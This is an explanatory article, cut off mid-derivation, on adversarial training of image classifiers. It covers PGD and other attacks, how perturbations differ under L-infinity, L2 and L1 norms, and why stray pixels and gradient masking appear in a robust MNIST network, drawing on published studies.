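# Pixel artifacts in adversarially trained image classifiers: why they remain and what they show

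## What does adversarial training do, and how are perturbations made?

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. It addresses a weakness in neural networks that researchers reported in 2013. Someone who knows how a network works can alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice, yet cause the network to give it a different label. Such a change is called an *adversarial perturbation*. Mądry's lecture slides, *Machine Learning*, give a well-known example in which a network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. After a faint pattern, multiplied by 0.005, is added to the photograph, the same network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. An optimization procedure chose the pattern's value at every pixel, though the result looks like television static.

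A *robust classifier* is a network that has gone through adversarial training, while a *standard classifier* learns only from ordinary images. Perturbations that fool a robust classifier are harder to find and look different. They often contain recognizable traits of some other object, but part of each one is usually meaningless to a person, such as isolated specks, grain, or a regular grid. These meaningless parts are *pixel artifacts*. They might come from the classifier or from the procedure that made the perturbation, and telling which requires some knowledge of that procedure.

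### The input gradient

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel (or three, in a color image). From these the network computes a score $S_c$ for every class $c$, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The *loss* measures how wrong the network's answer is. The usual choice is $-\log P_y$, where $P_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. This loss is close to zero when $P_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $P_y$ falls toward 0. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in a direction that lowers the loss.

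An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image in a direction that raises the loss. The *input gradient* gives this direction. It lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss (or a class score) changes as that pixel gets brighter. If the rate for a pixel is 4, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.04. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) displays these gradients as images and explains them as a linear approximation to the network that is accurate only near one image.

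Random noise is a poor substitute for the gradient because some pixel changes raise the loss and others lower it, and their expected total effect is zero. An attacker who cannot see inside the network can do better than noise, for example by using a perturbation made for a similar network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated the effect of changes that all push the output the same way. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in this way moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

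Goodfellow and colleagues also tried this on a very simple classifier, a logistic regression with no hidden layers that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. For this model, the straight-line approximation gives the exact worst-case perturbation. With $\epsilon$ at 0.25, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Yet they remarked that a person looking at the perturbation would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s. So an unreadable perturbation is not, on its own, a sign that something went wrong in making it.

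### Measuring a change, and the best step under each measure

Whether a perturbation is "small" depends on how its size is measured, and three measures are common. Suppose an image has four pixels and a perturbation changes them by (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2).

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.2.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares: √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.3.
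- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.5.

The *perturbation budget*, written $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a stated norm. Budgets in different norms do not convert into one another. In a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 has size 0.3 in L-infinity and 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 in L2. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in both.

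The best step also depends on the norm. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, give the general rule: the best step is the $v$ of size at most $\alpha$ with the largest dot product $v \cdot g$, where $g$ is the input gradient. For a gradient of (4, −2, 1, −2) and a step size of 0.1, the three norms give quite different steps.

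| Norm | Best step | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.9 |
| L2 | (0.08, −0.04, 0.02, −0.04) | 0.5 |
| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 |

Under L-infinity the limit applies to each pixel separately, so there is nothing to gain by holding back anywhere. Every pixel moves the full 0.1, and only the sign of its gradient counts. The third pixel has a quarter of the first one's influence and changes just as much. Under L2 the best step runs parallel to the gradient: divide by the gradient's length, which is 5 here, and multiply by 0.1. Under L1 all pixels draw on one shared total, and the attacker does best to put the whole of it into the pixel with the largest gradient. (The last column does not rank the norms, since a size of 0.1 permits much more total change under L-infinity than under L1.)

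The same classifier and the same image can therefore yield an even grain, a faint copy of the gradient, or a single dot. Longer attacks reduce these differences a little. Changing one pixel per step is slow, so Maini and colleagues spread each L1 step over a random number of pixels between 5 and 20. They also excluded pixels already at full black or white in the direction of the step, because the attack can otherwise get stuck trying to change them.

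### Projected gradient descent

A single L-infinity step of the full size $\epsilon$ is the *fast gradient sign method*, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It works as well as the straight-line approximation does, and over a whole budget that approximation is often poor in a deep network. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient before each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the center of their method. Its L-infinity form is

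$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ for the return to within the budget. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
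3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

The fourth step, projection, also depends on the norm. For L2, it shrinks every pixel's change by the same factor. For L1, it reduces the size of every pixel's change by the same amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero, so only the few large changes remain.

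PGD is still the default attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) calls it the standard reference attack for L-infinity robustness.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence that much higher peaks, if any exist, are hard to reach by following gradients. But the peaks lay far apart, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Two runs on one image can therefore reach nearly the same loss with quite different pixels, so a speck's exact position may depend more on the random start than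 on anything the classifier learned.

### The training objective and the 2017 results

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem. For a training set of $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it reads:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation $\delta_i$ that raises the loss on each image the most. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the resulting loss low on average. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe a training loop that draws a batch of images, attacks each one using the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. The next batch needs fresh perturbations because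 the network has changed.

Training updates the weights as if each perturbation were fixed, although the perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this under certain conditions, because the gradient of the maximum loss then equals the gradient of the loss at the perturbation that produces it. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, since their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate, local maxima. The case for the method is therefore empirical. In the 2017 experiments, the loss on attacked images fell steadily throughout training.

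The training objective has no term for how a perturbation looks, so if the perturbations of robust classifiers make more sense to people, that is a by-product of training.

Researchers measure success by *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) and 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. It got 98.8% of unaltered test digits right, and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts. With 40 steps and one start, it got 93.2% right. A standard network of the same design got 99.2% of unaltered digits right, and 6.4% under the one-step attack.

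CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, was much harder. The budget was 8 out of 255 brightness levels, and training used seven steps of size 2. The figures below are for the larger of the two networks that Mądry and colleagues tried.

| Training images | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
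| One-step perturbations | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD perturbations | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network in the middle row would have seemed almost perfectly robust if tested with the one-step attack alone, but PGD fooled it on every image. Robust accuracy depends on which attacks the testers tried, and a better attack can only lower it.

Network size also affected whether adversarial training worked. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, even when ordinary training of the same network worked well.

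These figures are from 2017, and later classifiers have done much better on CIFAR-10. The training method has changed less than the results. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) still describes adversarial training as the most effective defense and starts from the same min-max formulation.

### What the perturbations look like

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the input gradients of standard classifiers looked like noise, while those of robust classifiers followed edges and other features that a person would pick out. When they ran PGD with large budgets against a standard classifier, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original image. Against a robust classifier, the image took on traits of another class and could often pass for a member of it. Their explanation is that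 people ignore the small changes used in training, so a classifier that learns to ignore them too should end up closer to human vision.

The evidence for this striking contrast was informal. The researchers relied on their own judgments of appearance and called their look at gradients exploratory. "Noise" may also understate what the standard classifier's gradients contain, since an ordinary network's gradients had already provided usable information about where an object was. Simonyan and colleagues had used them, together with color segmentation, to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest. The error rate was 46.4%, somewhat better than the 50.0% of their purpose-built system from the year before.

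Tsipras and colleagues trained with perturbations of up to 1.5 in the L2 norm on MNIST, 0.314 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on a set of animal photographs from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For the pictures they showed, they raised these limits to 4, 4.7 and 40, so the animal photographs could change forty times as much as in training. They noted that changes this large can actually turn an image into another class, which makes it impossible to train against them.

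A pixel artifact is any part of a perturbation or an input gradient that people do not recognize as belonging to an object or class. It may or may not help to predict the label. Artifacts can imply different things about the classifier depending on the kind of picture they appear in.

An input gradient can show artifacts even without an attack. It describes the network at one exact image, and how it looks depends heavily on how it is rendered. For color images, Tsipras and colleagues clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the rest to fill the display range. Clipping hides how far the most extreme pixels are from the rest, and rescaling can make very faint grain visible.

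The min-max objective penalizes perturbations within the training budget. If one of them changes the classifier's answer, training has fallen short on that image, and any artifact in the perturbation may be part of the reason.

A much larger perturbation, made for viewing, goes beyond the range that training covered. Specks in it may appear only because no training image constrained the network that far out. The stray pixels in the digit pictures of Mądry and colleagues appeared in such a perturbation. The network had trained against L-infinity changes of 0.3, while the pictures came from an attack with an L2 budget of 4.

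## Where do the stray pixels in the original handwritten-digit result come from?

The digit pictures with stray pixels come from an appendix to the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. They show MNIST digits, which are white strokes on a black background, after PGD with an L2 budget of 4 altered them enough to fool the network trained against L-infinity changes of 0.3. The researchers included the pictures to show how large an L2 change of 4 is. They reported that the network kept quite good accuracy at L2 budgets as high as 4.5, and that the altered digits could mislead people too.

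Zack M. Davis used the figure in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on whether training can remove such failures, which the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had disagreed about. Davis pointed out that the attack makes changes a person can understand. It deletes part of the loop of a 9 to leave a 7 or a 4, and the middle-left of an 8 to leave a 3. The network therefore appears to be "seeing the same digits we are". However, Davis noted in a footnote that "non-human-meaningful pixelly artifacts" remain in the figure's second row, and that networks trained this way are still vulnerable to attacks that use second derivatives or no gradients.

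The network's first layer offers an explanation for both the specks and the vulnerability.

### Three brightness thresholds

The digit network is small enough to inspect weight by weight. Its first layer has 32 filters, each a small grid of weights that slides over the image and adds up the pixels beneath it. A filter in a standard network mixes neighboring pixels. In the robust network, Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the 32 filters did any work, and that each of those had a single non-zero weight, so it responded to one pixel at a time. The network then adds a constant and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is

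$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

where $x$ is the pixel's brightness. The output is zero until $x$ passes $\beta/\alpha$, then rises in a straight line. In other words, the filter is a brightness threshold. Nobody designed these thresholds. They emerged in two robust networks that started from different random weights, and the standard network had nothing like them.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) report in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that the three filters of one of the two robust networks are approximately $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6(x-0.3))$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.34(x-0.3))$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.86(x-0.7))$. The table shows each filter's output for a black and a white pixel, before and after the largest change that training allowed.

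| Pixel | Brightness | 0.6(x − 0.3) | 1.34(x − 0.3) | 0.86(x − 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background, brightened by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White ink, dimmed by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
| White ink | 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

The lower threshold is right at the perturbation limit used in training, so an L-infinity attack of 0.3 can brighten every background pixel by the full amount allowed without changing any of these outputs. The attack can weaken the response to ink, but dimmed ink still produces a clear signal, while the background produces none.

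Mądry and colleagues found that the second layer relied on the three thresholded copies of the image, and that the final layer's biases strongly favored some digits over others. They suggested that these biases made the network less likely to predict digits that an attacker can easily fake. But when they built all these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

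### What an L2 budget of 4 allows

An L2 budget of 4 means that the squared changes may add up to 16. (Davis describes the norm as the sum of the squares, without the root, which would make the budget far smaller.) An attacker could use it in any of these ways:

- turn 16 pixels from black to white;
- change 177 pixels by 0.3 each;
- change all 784 pixels by 0.14 each.

The network was trained to withstand a change of 0.3 in every pixel, which has an L2 norm of 8.4, far over the budget. Such a change leaves a digit easy to read, whereas changing 16 well-chosen pixels can close a gap in a stroke. The slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) make a similar comparison on MNIST, where uniform noise within an L-infinity limit had a larger L2 norm than most of the displayed changes that turned one digit into another.

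The L2 limit therefore excludes the haze that the thresholds block, but it allows a background pixel to be raised from 0 to 1, which they do not block. Such a pixel produces the same three outputs as real ink. L-infinity training never showed the network such a pixel, so the training objective did not discourage this response.

PGD has trouble finding these changes because it follows the input gradient. For the filter $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6(x-0.3))$, the slope is 0.6 when the pixel is brighter than 0.3 and zero when it is darker. Making a black pixel slightly brighter has no effect through any of the three filters, so the gradient does not reflect the effect of making it much brighter. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so the attack has almost no gradient to follow across most of the image. The gradient there is not exactly zero because the other 29 filters, which Tramèr and Boneh describe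 as having very small weights, still respond below 0.3.

This is a case of *gradient masking*, in which a network's gradients are not useful to an attacker but its answers are no more secure. To check for it directly, Tramèr and Boneh took a randomly chosen digit and computed one perturbation with PGD and another with an attack that uses no gradients, then plotted the loss for mixtures of the two. The loss was flat and then rose suddenly. The gradient-free attack had found an error in a direction at right angles to the one that PGD explored.

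Other researchers had blamed the robust network's gradients for being small everywhere. Tramèr and Boneh objected that small gradients would also hamper PGD under L-infinity, which they do not. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, few pixels can cross a threshold, so the loss changes smoothly and PGD can increase it even though the gradients are small. Their own robust network's accuracy was 91.1% under L-infinity PGD and 98.5% under a gradient-free L-infinity attack, so PGD was the stronger attack.

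### What the thresholds predict for the figure

These facts suggest why the pictures look as they do. The explanation below is inference, because Tramèr and Boneh tested the mechanism but did not analyze the pictures.

Erasing pixels should be easier than drawing them. A white pixel is above both thresholds, so its gradient is informative until the pixel is dimmed to 0.3, where the three filters treat it as background. Dimming a pixel from 1 to 0.3 uses 0.49 of the perturbation budget of 16, so the budget allows 32 erased pixels. Drawing a fully white pixel uses 1, so the budget allows only 16, and PGD gets almost no gradient signal to start drawing one. All the changes that Davis names are deletions, which is consistent with this account.

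Any brightness the attack adds should appear mostly next to strokes, because stroke edges contain gray pixels, and those already above 0.3 have a useful gradient.

The background should keep some of the noise from the attack's random start. A random start that used the whole L2 budget would change pixels by about 0.14 (root mean square). A black pixel cannot get darker, so this noise shows up as scattered faint gray. Because the noise is below the threshold, it barely affects the loss, so the gradient does little to remove it. Projection shrinks the noise along with the rest of the perturbation but never brings it to zero.

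PGD may have brightened some of the specks rather than just leaving them in place. If the starting noise followed a bell curve, about one background pixel in fifty would begin above 0.3, or roughly a dozen per image. Those pixels would have a working gradient, so PGD could brighten them into isolated dots. If the noise were spread evenly between two limits, no background pixel would start above 0.25 and these dots would not form. Mądry and colleagues do not specify the starting noise for the L2 attack, or whether the attack took L2 steps or the sign steps used in training. With sign steps, even the tiny gradients from the weak filters could move background pixels by a full step and produce grain.

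So a stray pixel in the figure could be noise that has no effect on the network's output, or it could be a dot that the network treats as ink. The pixel's appearance alone does not show which it is. The trained network is public, so anyone could test this by restoring each stray pixel to its original value and checking whether the output changes.

### Attacks that do not use gradients

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the *Pointwise Attack*, which works in much this way. It adds black and white specks to an image until the network misclassifies it, then resets the specks one by one, keeping each reset only if the network is still wrong. It stops when it can reset no more, so every remaining speck is necessary for the misclassification.

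The attack needed to change a median of 4 of the 784 pixels to fool the robust network that Mądry and colleagues had released, compared with 9 for an ordinary, undefended network. When the attack could change 12 pixels, the robust network classified none of the attacked digits correctly, while the ordinary one classified 19% correctly. Black and white specks placed without optimization also fooled the robust network more easily, with a median of 13.5 specks needed, compared with 44 for the ordinary network.

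This makes sense because a standard filter averages a bright speck with its neighbors, whereas a one-pixel threshold passes it on at full strength. The threshold blocks faint haze, but it leaves the network vulnerable to a few bright pixels.

Mądry's group had earlier invited outsiders to attack the digit network within the L-infinity limit of 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit and used an attack that keeps the sum of the changes small. Their attack changed single pixels by large amounts but caused little visible distortion overall.

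The *Boundary Attack* was the most revealing tool for L2. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it toward the original while keeping it misclassified. It needs only the network's predicted class, so a flat loss does not hinder it. Schott and colleagues ran it on the released network. Tramèr and Boneh trained their own networks of the same design, as did Maini and colleagues. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every L2 attack in the test.

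| Test | Trained against | L2 budget | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, Boundary Attack | Accuracy, all L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues | L-infinity | 1.5 | 88% | 37% | 35% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | L-infinity | 2.0 | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Maini and colleagues | L-infinity | 2.0 | 68.8% | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | L2 | 2.0 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| Maini and colleagues | L2 | 2.0 | 69.2% | 81.4% | 69.2% |

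PGD overestimates the accuracy of the networks trained against L-infinity by at least 50 percentage points. For the networks trained against L2, PGD is the stronger attack, as expected. Judged by PGD alone, Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity network would even seem more robust to L2 changes than the network trained against L2. But against all the L2 attacks, the L-infinity network did barely better than their undefended network, which scored 8.5%.

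Giving PGD more computing power does not necessarily fix this. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared several L2 attacks on a range of MNIST networks. The second-best attack, a compute-heavy version of PGD, overstated robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average and 50.4 in the worst case, relative to the strongest result from any attack. A new gradient-free attack was never more than 5 points off.

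Schott and colleagues found that the median L2 change needed to fool the released network was 1.4, about the same as turning two pixels from black to white. Mądry and colleagues' earlier plot, based on PGD, implied a median above 5. The pictures in the 2017 figure, made with a budget of 4, therefore show changes much larger than the smallest ones that fool the network.

### What the smaller perturbations look like

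Schott and colleagues also showed the smallest L2 perturbation that any of their attacks found for each digit in a random sample. For the robust network, the changes were clearly visible but made little sense to a person. They did not resemble the edited strokes that Davis described.

This weakens the claim that the network recognizes digits as people do. If PGD gets useful gradients mainly from ink, it will mainly change strokes, even if other changes would also have fooled the network. The readable deletions in the 2017 figure may therefore partly reflect the attack's inability to find other changes. They still show that the network responds to strokes, but not that a person would notice the same things in every image the network misreads.

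A comparison in the same study is some evidence that gradient-free attacks don't produce unreadable changes on every network. Schott and colleagues built a classifier called *analysis by synthesis*, which has a separate generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. The smallest perturbations that fooled it were often readable, and many of the resulting images looked halfway between two digits. It got 80% of digits right at an L2 budget of 1.5, against 35% for the robust network. One of the attacks on this classifier could bias the comparison, because it moves the image toward the classifier's own picture of another digit, which would tend to look readable.

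Under L-infinity changes of 0.3, analysis by synthesis classified only 8% of digits correctly, compared with 88% for the robust network. A classifier can thus have readable L2 perturbations and still fail badly under another norm. In a preliminary trial, the method also classified only 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

Schott and colleagues ran another test that bears on stray pixels. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a classifier was at least 90% confident that the image was a 1. Both the ordinary network and the robust one reached that confidence on images that no person could recognize, so even the robust network can classify noise as a digit when the image is far from real digits.

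### Did training fail?

Schott and colleagues wrote that the robust network "overfits" the L-infinity norm. Tramèr and Boneh thought this somewhat unfair, since the network does exactly what it was trained to do. They seem right as far as the training objective goes, which covered L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. No attack in these tests brought accuracy within that limit much below 90%.

Some of this specialization may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that it is for a simple artificial problem, in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature, $x_0$, usually equals the label. Each of many weak features is very noisy and has an average of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$ can shift the average of every weak feature to $-\eta y$, so that they point to the wrong label. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can instead reverse the strong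 feature without changing the others.

Suppose a classifier receives an example whose strong feature indicates +1 while its weak features indicate −1. It might be a +1 example after the L-infinity attack or a −1 example after the L1 attack, and the two look the same. Either answer is wrong in one of the two cases. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore always add up to 100%, so on average it does no better than guessing. A classifier that resists L-infinity changes has to rely on the strong feature, and a large change to that one input can defeat it. The digit network's reliance on single bright pixels looks similar, though the theorem covers only the artificial problem.

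Real digits allow a better compromise. Maini and colleagues trained a network against L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together. At each step, their attack computes the best update under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The resulting network classified 58.4% of digits correctly under the worst of all the attacks, compared with 3.7% for the network they trained against L-infinity attacks alone. Under L-infinity attacks, however, its accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for the L-infinity network.

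Maini and colleagues also found that first-layer filters with one non-zero weight were common in the L-infinity network and absent from the networks trained against only L2 or only L1. With suitable step sizes, the combined attack produced fewer of them. But they cautioned that the number of such filters does not consistently predict masking. A network with more of them sometimes did better against gradient-free attacks than one with fewer.

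Tramèr and Boneh found that their L2-trained network could have reached a lower training loss by learning thresholds, because thresholds would have blocked the PGD attack used in training. It did not learn them, so its loss was higher but it was much more robust. Their networks trained on all three norms did learn thresholds, which partly masked the gradients for L1 and L2. A network trained against PGD can therefore lower its loss by making its errors harder for PGD to find, and a falling loss does not show whether this has happened.

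### From digits to photographs

Thresholds work on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied this with a theoretical model and then with real images in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In the model, every pixel is either −1 or +1, and each class has a typical pattern that its examples copy with random errors. Any L-infinity change smaller than 1 leaves each pixel's sign intact, so a threshold at zero restores the original image. If there are not too many random errors, a classifier with that threshold can be almost fully robust after learning from a single example. Without the threshold, a linear classifier needs more examples as the number of pixels grows.

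The researchers replaced the first layer of a digit network with two fixed thresholds, one at the training budget $\epsilon$ and one at $1-\epsilon$. On MNIST, the altered network reached good robust accuracy with significantly fewer training images. Against attacks of size 0.1, the thresholds gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness even with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the researchers saw no significant difference between thresholds and the usual design.

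The MNIST result seems to conflict with the failure of the hand-built network in 2017. The smaller budget of 0.1 may explain part of the gap, and the kind of threshold may also matter. Schott and colleagues tested an ordinary network that first rounds every pixel to black or white, and it still got 64% of digits right at the full budget of 0.3. Rounding removes any change that does not cross the midpoint, whereas a ReLU threshold lets through the dimming of white ink. Under L2 changes of 1.5, the rounding network got only 3% right, compared with 8% for the same kind of network without rounding. Thresholds can thus produce much of the L-infinity robustness seen on MNIST without improving L2 robustness.

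Photographs contain every shade between dark and light, so no fixed cutoff separates the meaningful pixels from the rest. A threshold cannot filter out a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 without losing real detail.

The masking also disappears on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues attacked a network trained against L-infinity, using an L2 budget of 0.5. Its accuracy was 59.0% under PGD, 65.5% under the Boundary Attack, and 57.3% under all the L2 attacks combined. Unlike on digits, PGD found nearly everything the other methods found.

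Schmidt and colleagues found a different problem on CIFAR-10, where their robust network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. This gap was small on MNIST. The thresholds are therefore a plausible cause of the specks in the 2017 digits, but they are unlikely to explain similar specks in photographs. The attack's own steps and the way a network samples its input are more likely causes there.

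## Which patterns come from the attack and the network's layout?

In photographs, patterns can come from the attack or from the network's *layout* (the type, size and order of its layers), which both have little to do with what the classifier has learned to recognize. The attack turns an input gradient into a finished perturbation in several steps, some of which add grain. Designers choose the layout before training, and most layouts shrink the image several times as it passes through the network. Each reduction can leave a regular grid in the input gradient.

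### Grain from the attack's steps

In a patch of clear sky, the gradient may be close to zero everywhere and its sign almost random. An L-infinity step uses only the sign, so it adds full-strength grain even to a region like this, which hardly matters to the classifier. After a single step without a random start, each of a pixel's three color values has moved up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, so the whole perturbation contains only eight colors.

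Taking more attack steps brings only some pixels closer to the limit. The 2017 settings for CIFAR-10 use seven steps of 2 brightness levels within a budget of 8. If the starting noise is uniform between −8 and +8, a pixel that moves upward at every step gains at most 14 levels, so it reaches the limit only if it started at −6 or higher. About one in eight such pixels falls short, and twenty steps would bring them all to the limit. But where the gradient's sign keeps alternating, a pixel stays near its random starting value however many steps the attack takes.

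Random grain alone has little effect on a classifier's accuracy. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) randomly raised or lowered every pixel of 200 ImageNet photographs by 0.02. The average accuracy of four standard classifiers stayed at 81.8%. A perturbation of the same size, optimized against one of the four, cut that network's accuracy from 83% to zero.

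To see what the grain obscured, Menn and colleagues gave each of 270 other standard networks ten copies of a photograph with different random noise, then averaged the 2,700 resulting perturbations. Objects became visible, mostly as negatives, because the perturbations had been subtracting the object from the photograph. Twelve people choosing among 20 classes matched 80.7% of the averaged perturbations to the right class, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. The 80.7% figure excludes the best and worst scores in each group.

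Averaging over networks removes noise from the attack, but it also removes anything that only one network responds to. Some of the grain that vanished was probably of this second kind and exploited the attacked network specifically. That network's own grainy perturbation reduced its accuracy to 0%, while the averaged perturbation, rescaled to the same size, left it at 13%. On the three other networks, the grainy perturbation was much weaker than the averaged one, leaving accuracy at about 66% on two of them and 58.5% on the third.

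### Clipping and display

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and attacks usually clip values outside that range. On a white wall, clipping removes every upward change and keeps the downward ones, while on a gray wall it can leave both. The perturbation therefore contains an outline of the brightest and darkest parts of the photograph, which a viewer could mistake for something the classifier has learned. Menn and colleagues did not clip the perturbations they made for averaging, because clipping affects how recognizable perturbations are.

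Menn and colleagues rescaled their perturbations for display to match the mean and variance of ordinary images. If those images have a standard deviation of about 0.2, the rescaling multiplies a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.02 by ten. It also gives weak and strong perturbations the same contrast, so the pictures show a perturbation's pattern but not its original magnitude.

For targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen class, they instead multiplied each perturbation until its largest value was 0.5. Under that rule, one extreme pixel determines how much all the others are scaled, and the grain around it can become too faint to see. The same perturbation may therefore look grainy in one paper and clean in another that scales it differently.

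### One robust classifier, three norms

The choice of norm has a larger effect. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) attacked a single robust classifier under three norms. The classifier was a ResNet50, a common 50-layer network, adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs with L2 perturbations and then trained further against several norms. To create *visual counterfactuals*, altered images that show what would lead the classifier to choose a different class, the researchers raised the probability of a target class as far as the attack's budget allowed.

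One of the norms was L1.5, between L1 and L2. The best step under this norm is proportional to the square of the gradient, with the sign kept, so a pixel with a quarter of another's influence changes a sixteenth as much. The table shows what each budget allows in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 color values. The last three columns give the share of judgments in which 18 machine learning researchers judged that an altered image was realistic, that it had gained meaningful features of the new class, and that the changes were subtle yet understandable.

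| Norm | Budget | Values it could change from 0 to 1 | Equal change to all values | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 400 | 400 | 0.003 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| L1.5 | 50 | 353 | 0.018 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| L2 | 12 | 144 | 0.031 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

In a photograph of a dung beetle, the L1 attack turned single pixels extreme, unnatural colors. The L2 attack changed both the beetle and the background, while the L1.5 attack mostly changed the beetle. All three attacks used the same classifier weights, so the isolated dots depended on the attack, not on the classifier alone.

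The classifier still made some difference. Boreiko and colleagues also scored the images by their statistical distance from real photographs, where lower is better. Further training against several norms improved the L1 score from 27.6 to 22.6 but left the L2 score almost unchanged, at 15.6 and 15.5. The comparison of norms is also imperfect because the optimizers differed. L1 and L2 used a version of PGD, but L1.5 has no efficient projection step, so the researchers had to write a different optimizer for it.

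### How a stride makes a checkerboard

Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights, called *kernels*, across an image. The *stride* is the distance a kernel moves between one output and the next. A stride of 2 halves the width and height, and it has a side effect on the gradient, which Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, demonstrate with the kernel

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

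Apply it with stride 2 to an image $x$ of 16 by 16 pixels. Counting rows and columns from zero, each output is

$$z_{i,j} = x_{2i,2j} + x_{2i,2j+1} + x_{2i+1,2j} - x_{2i+1,2j+1}$$

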